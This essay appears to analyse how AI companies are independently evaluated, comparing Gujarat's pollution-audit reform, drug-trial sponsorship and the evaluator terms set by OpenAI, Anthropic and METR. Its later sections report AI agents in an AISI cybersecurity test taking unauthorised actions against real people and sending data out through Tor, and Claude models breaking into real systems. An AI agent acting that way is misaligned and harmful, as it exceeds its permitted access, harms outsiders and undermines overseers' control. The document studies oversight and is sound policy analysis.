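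About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends on a few very dirty plants. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations.

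The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that reduced their pollution were mostly those far above the limit, which may be because the regulator treated them more harshly. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70 per cent of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

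The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. The bonus for accuracy may have helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began. But it started for everyone in the reformed system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed to the jump.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. If auditors were paid more but nobody repeated their readings, they could take the extra money without doing better work. If the colleges repeated readings but plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still get work. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

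### Who pays for drug trials

Medicine has far more data on what happens when a product's maker pays for its tests. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, examined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

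Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and for the second as low. They had only four papers on harmful effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

This is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the sponsors at random. Companies may pay for trials of the drugs that look most promising. Suppose 64 per cent of the drugs tested by companies are effective, compared with 50 per cent of those tested by universities. Industry-funded trials would then be 1.28 times as likely to succeed even if every researcher was honest. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger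 claim than this kind of comparison can support.

They also found, based on six papers, that conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in industry-funded studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. This is harder to explain by the drugs being promising, because a good drug should produce good results but gives researchers no reason to describe those results inaccurately.

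Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80 per cent). The cause is again uncertain, because companies may prefer to fund a trial alone when they are confident of the result.

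Industry-funded studies did as well as others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. A study could pass all of these checks and still be biased by the choice of what to study or what to compare it with. An AI company could likewise pay for a technically excellent evaluation of a risk it already has good reason to think is low.

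### OpenAI's terms for outside testers

In November 2025 OpenAI published the terms on which outsiders test its models before release, with extracts from its contracts. It offers to pay every assessor, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This prevents the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor who wants another contract still has a reason to favor OpenAI.

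OpenAI decides how much access each evaluation needs. By default, assessors get models that OpenAI intends to release. For some evaluations, it has also supplied versions with fewer safeguards or let assessors read the model's written reasoning.

The rules on publication are stricter. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check the facts. In one contract extract, confidential information includes the assessor's own work and the terms of the contract. Under another, researchers can publish results from publicly available models without OpenAI's approval, and most other information stops being confidential after two years unless it is a trade secret.

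Under these terms, an assessor who finds a serious fault in an unreleased model generally needs OpenAI's permission to tell anyone. This requirement fails IEEE's test of managerial independence, under which checkers can report without the developer's prior approval. OpenAI points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that it reviewed before publication. Those examples show that OpenAI approves some reports, but the public would probably not know if it had ever refused one.

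### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic's terms used to be similar. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review of its August 2026 Risk Report or removed any part of the review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during its checks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a different arrangement on 15 October. A team from METR had begun work as embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's. (IEEE uses "embedded" for checking done by the developer's own staff.) Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they work in Anthropic's offices on its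 equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. But evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they conclude from it. Anthropic also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

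METR's first reports under the new terms came out three weeks later. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could say that information had been removed and whether the findings depended heavily on it. METR used that right to disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under a contract like the one in OpenAI's first extract, which treats even its terms as confidential, an assessor might not have been free to disclose this.

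Anthropic's other main arrangement is with Accenture, a large consulting company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

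Accenture also has a reason to want Claude to sell well. Its main business includes helping companies and governments adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. An unfavourable report on Claude's safety could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on 18 September 2026. On the same day, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what outside evaluators want from AI companies. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, SecureBio and other evaluators, and would benefit if companies accepted the conditions.

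| | OpenAI, November 2025 | Anthropic with METR, October 2026 | AI Evaluator Forum, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Offers payment to all assessors, regardless of results | Evaluators should have no shares in the company and no financial dependence on it | No payment tied to findings, no other significant business with the company, and funding that would survive a bad report |
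| Access | Models intended for release, and more where the evaluation requires it | Similar to an employee's | Equal to that of senior staff who do the same kind of work, including private conversations with employees |
| Publication | OpenAI must approve | Anthropic has no veto but can remove non-public information | Evaluators have full editorial control, and companies can remove information only to protect listed interests |
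| Openness about terms | One sample contract makes its own terms confidential | METR can say whether Anthropic removed anything important | Evaluators disclose their access and terms |

The Forum also asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise, to let them speak directly to the board, and not to sue them over unflattering reports. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic appears to break the Forum's condition about other significant business.

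METR's arrangement comes much closer to the Forum's conditions, but it also shows a weakness in them. The conditions let companies protect interests including intellectual property and security, so Anthropic's stated reason for its removals, to avoid helping competitors, would probably qualify. An evaluator could therefore work under all of the Forum's conditions and still publish a conclusion without most of the evidence for it.

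Evaluators can gain some independence by choosing when to report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise that examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The exercise assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically instead of at each release. An evaluator that sets its own schedule has less reason to rush for a launch, and a company has less chance to choose a convenient time to be evaluated.

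### Goodwill, scarcity and shared beliefs

Critics object that this access depends on the companies' goodwill. Anthropic invited METR and could choose not to invite it again. After METR's first review of Anthropic in 2025, its staff acknowledged that they had taken many of the company's answers on trust, and that their methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Employee-like access makes such answers easier to check, but evaluators who want to keep that access still have a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

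Companies can point to their public promises. Anthropic says it committed to stronger outside assessment in September 2026 and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Breaking such a promise would embarrass the company, especially if the evaluator was free to say why it had left. The Forum doesn't think promises are enough, and wants conditions like its own to be standardised and enforced.

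Few organisations can do this work, so METR is involved in several projects with Anthropic. It has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, tested the company's monitoring systems by attacking them, and signed an agreement to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic says this agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it could miss it in all of these projects.

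The pool of evaluators may grow. Anthropic and Accenture are both funding this kind of work, and Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and talking to Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. But more competition may not make evaluators more honest. Duflo and colleagues point out that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, whereas in Gujarat dozens of firms competed and many gave plants the readings they wanted. Duflo and colleagues add that recent American experience suggests concentration without oversight is not enough to keep reports reliable.

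Some critics also say evaluators share an ideology with the people they evaluate. They argue that many safety researchers, inside and outside the companies, come from the same circles, particularly effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. This could make evaluators too lenient with friends or too ready to believe that AI will soon become extremely powerful.

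In November, METR thought Anthropic might have crossed a warning threshold that the company said it had not. This disagreement counts against the first suspicion but does little to answer the second. If both organisations overestimated what AI can do, they would probably agree that the danger was worth studying and argue only about how close it was.

The best way to counter a shared belief is to involve people who don't hold it. The Forum asks companies to let evaluators explain where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Repeatable tests also help, because sceptics can run them without sharing the author's views. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. However, outsiders can't repeat an analysis that relies on a company's private records.

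### When the evaluator makes a mistake

Government evaluators don't need fees from AI companies, but governments have interests of their own. The American institute, CAISI, compares Chinese models with American ones for a government that wants American companies to win. The British government signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 to explore using AI in public services, while its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both companies' models. AISI also needs the developers to switch off their safeguards for some of its tests.

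AISI faced a more direct conflict of interest in July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unauthorised actions against real people. Its investigators then had to judge their own institute's conduct as well as the agents'. AISI's *Incident Report* is fairly frank. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it says it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models became more capable. It had no system to monitor the test live. The actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when the security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

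In some runs, a set-up mistake also made the test instructions wrong, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. No one had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse their internet access, because AISI had not thought this necessary.

These admissions are more convincing than praise, because AISI had a reason to leave them out. AISI also says that it isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert and is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring. It is a less reliable judge of its own general standard. In the report, AISI calls itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", but concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

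AISI is checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour and intends to have METR carry out an independent review. The two organisations had not agreed on what the review would cover when AISI published the report. If METR examines only what the agents did, it will mostly repeat AISI's own work on the transcripts. To judge AISI's conduct, METR would need to know who approved the internet access, what warnings they had, and whether earlier tests had gone wrong in the same way. It would also need to be free to publish its findings without AISI's approval.

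### Illinois's SB 315 and compliance audits

All these arrangements are voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require such audits.

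A compliance audit checks whether a company has followed the rules that apply to it, including promises in its own published safety policy, while a model test checks what the model does. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and to show the results to a senior safety officer before release. An auditor would ask for the test report and the dates when the officer received it and the model was released. If these records show that the developer kept its promise, the developer passes.

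A company can keep its promise to test a model but run a poor test, such as one that uses 20 easy questions or gives the model no tools. An outside evaluator who tested the model properly might find that it gives dangerous help. A company can also skip a test it promised to run, and the model can turn out to be harmless. An audit can verify that a company follows its policy without showing that the policy is adequate, which resembles the difference between verification and validation.

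Audits can still find things that tests of the finished model would not. An auditor with access to the company's records might discover that it ignored an internal warning, changed the model after testing it, or forgot to report an incident. But if a developer can choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the usual system in Gujarat, where the law also required an annual audit.

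### Comparing the proposals with Gujarat

Pooled funding has support from both evaluators and companies. AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps through a tax or levy, and the fund would pay the evaluators. Gujarat provides some evidence for this, but only in combination with the other reforms, because plants there lost the power to choose their auditors as well as to pay them. If AI companies paid into a pool but still picked their evaluators, a lenient evaluator would still get more work.

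Random assignment would solve that problem, but AI has too few evaluators for it to work as it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a company's systems work, and would lose that knowledge by moving every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated work such as financial auditing. A public body could assign each AI company an evaluator for several years, and choose at random only when more than one was qualified. This would at least stop a company from choosing an evaluator because it shares the company's views.

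None of the Forum's conditions asks anyone to recheck the evaluators' work, although rechecks were central to the Gujarat reform. They don't need to cover everything. If an evaluator falsifies ten results and somebody repeats a random fifth of all results, the chance that at least one false result gets a second look is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89 per cent

A second evaluator could check AI test results by rerunning a random sample of the tests on the same version of the model. Because a model's answers vary between runs, each recheck would need enough attempts to distinguish a false report from chance variation.

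Rechecking is harder when the result is a judgement. A pollution reading has a correct value, so a second engineer with the same instrument should get roughly the same number. But two honest evaluators could read the same evidence about how fast AI is accelerating research and reach different conclusions, as METR and Anthropic did. Paying evaluators for agreement in such cases would be a mistake, because it would reward them for guessing what the second evaluator would conclude. The second evaluator could still check whether the first had left out important evidence, but would need the same access to the company.

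Another proposal is for governments to license private verification bodies and let AI companies choose among them. The Gujarat evidence is discouraging. Every auditor in the usual system had a government certificate, met qualification requirements, and could lose the certificate for false reports, yet auditors still overstated compliance by almost 29 percentage points. Licensing can keep out unqualified auditors, but it didn't stop qualified ones from misreporting when plants could choose them and nobody checked their readings. To do better, a licensing body would probably have to assign the evaluators, or at least recheck their results.

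*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four assurance levels for audits. The lowest involves a limited examination over a short period, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The levels would help the public distinguish a quick look at a company's report from months inside its offices. But they describe the work an auditor was supposed to do, so they are informative only if somebody confirms that the auditor did it. Gujarat's rules already specified three visits a year and a list of pollutants to measure, yet the low prices of audits suggest that some auditors skipped the measurements.

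Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole Gujarat package cost about $1,300 per plant, including the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300. An AI evaluation costs far more than a visit to a textile factory, and nobody has a comparable estimate of its benefits. The Gujarat study also lasted only two years, and the researchers note that over a longer period, plants or auditors might have learned to bribe the people who did the rechecks.

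More truthful reports reduced pollution in Gujarat mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. Plants slightly above the limit had little to fear from the regulator and barely reduced their pollution. AI developers are often in the same position. The Belfer Center found a specific public response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings it examined. Better-paid and better-protected evaluators may report more problems, but a company has much more reason to fix them if a regulator can block a release or impose a fine.
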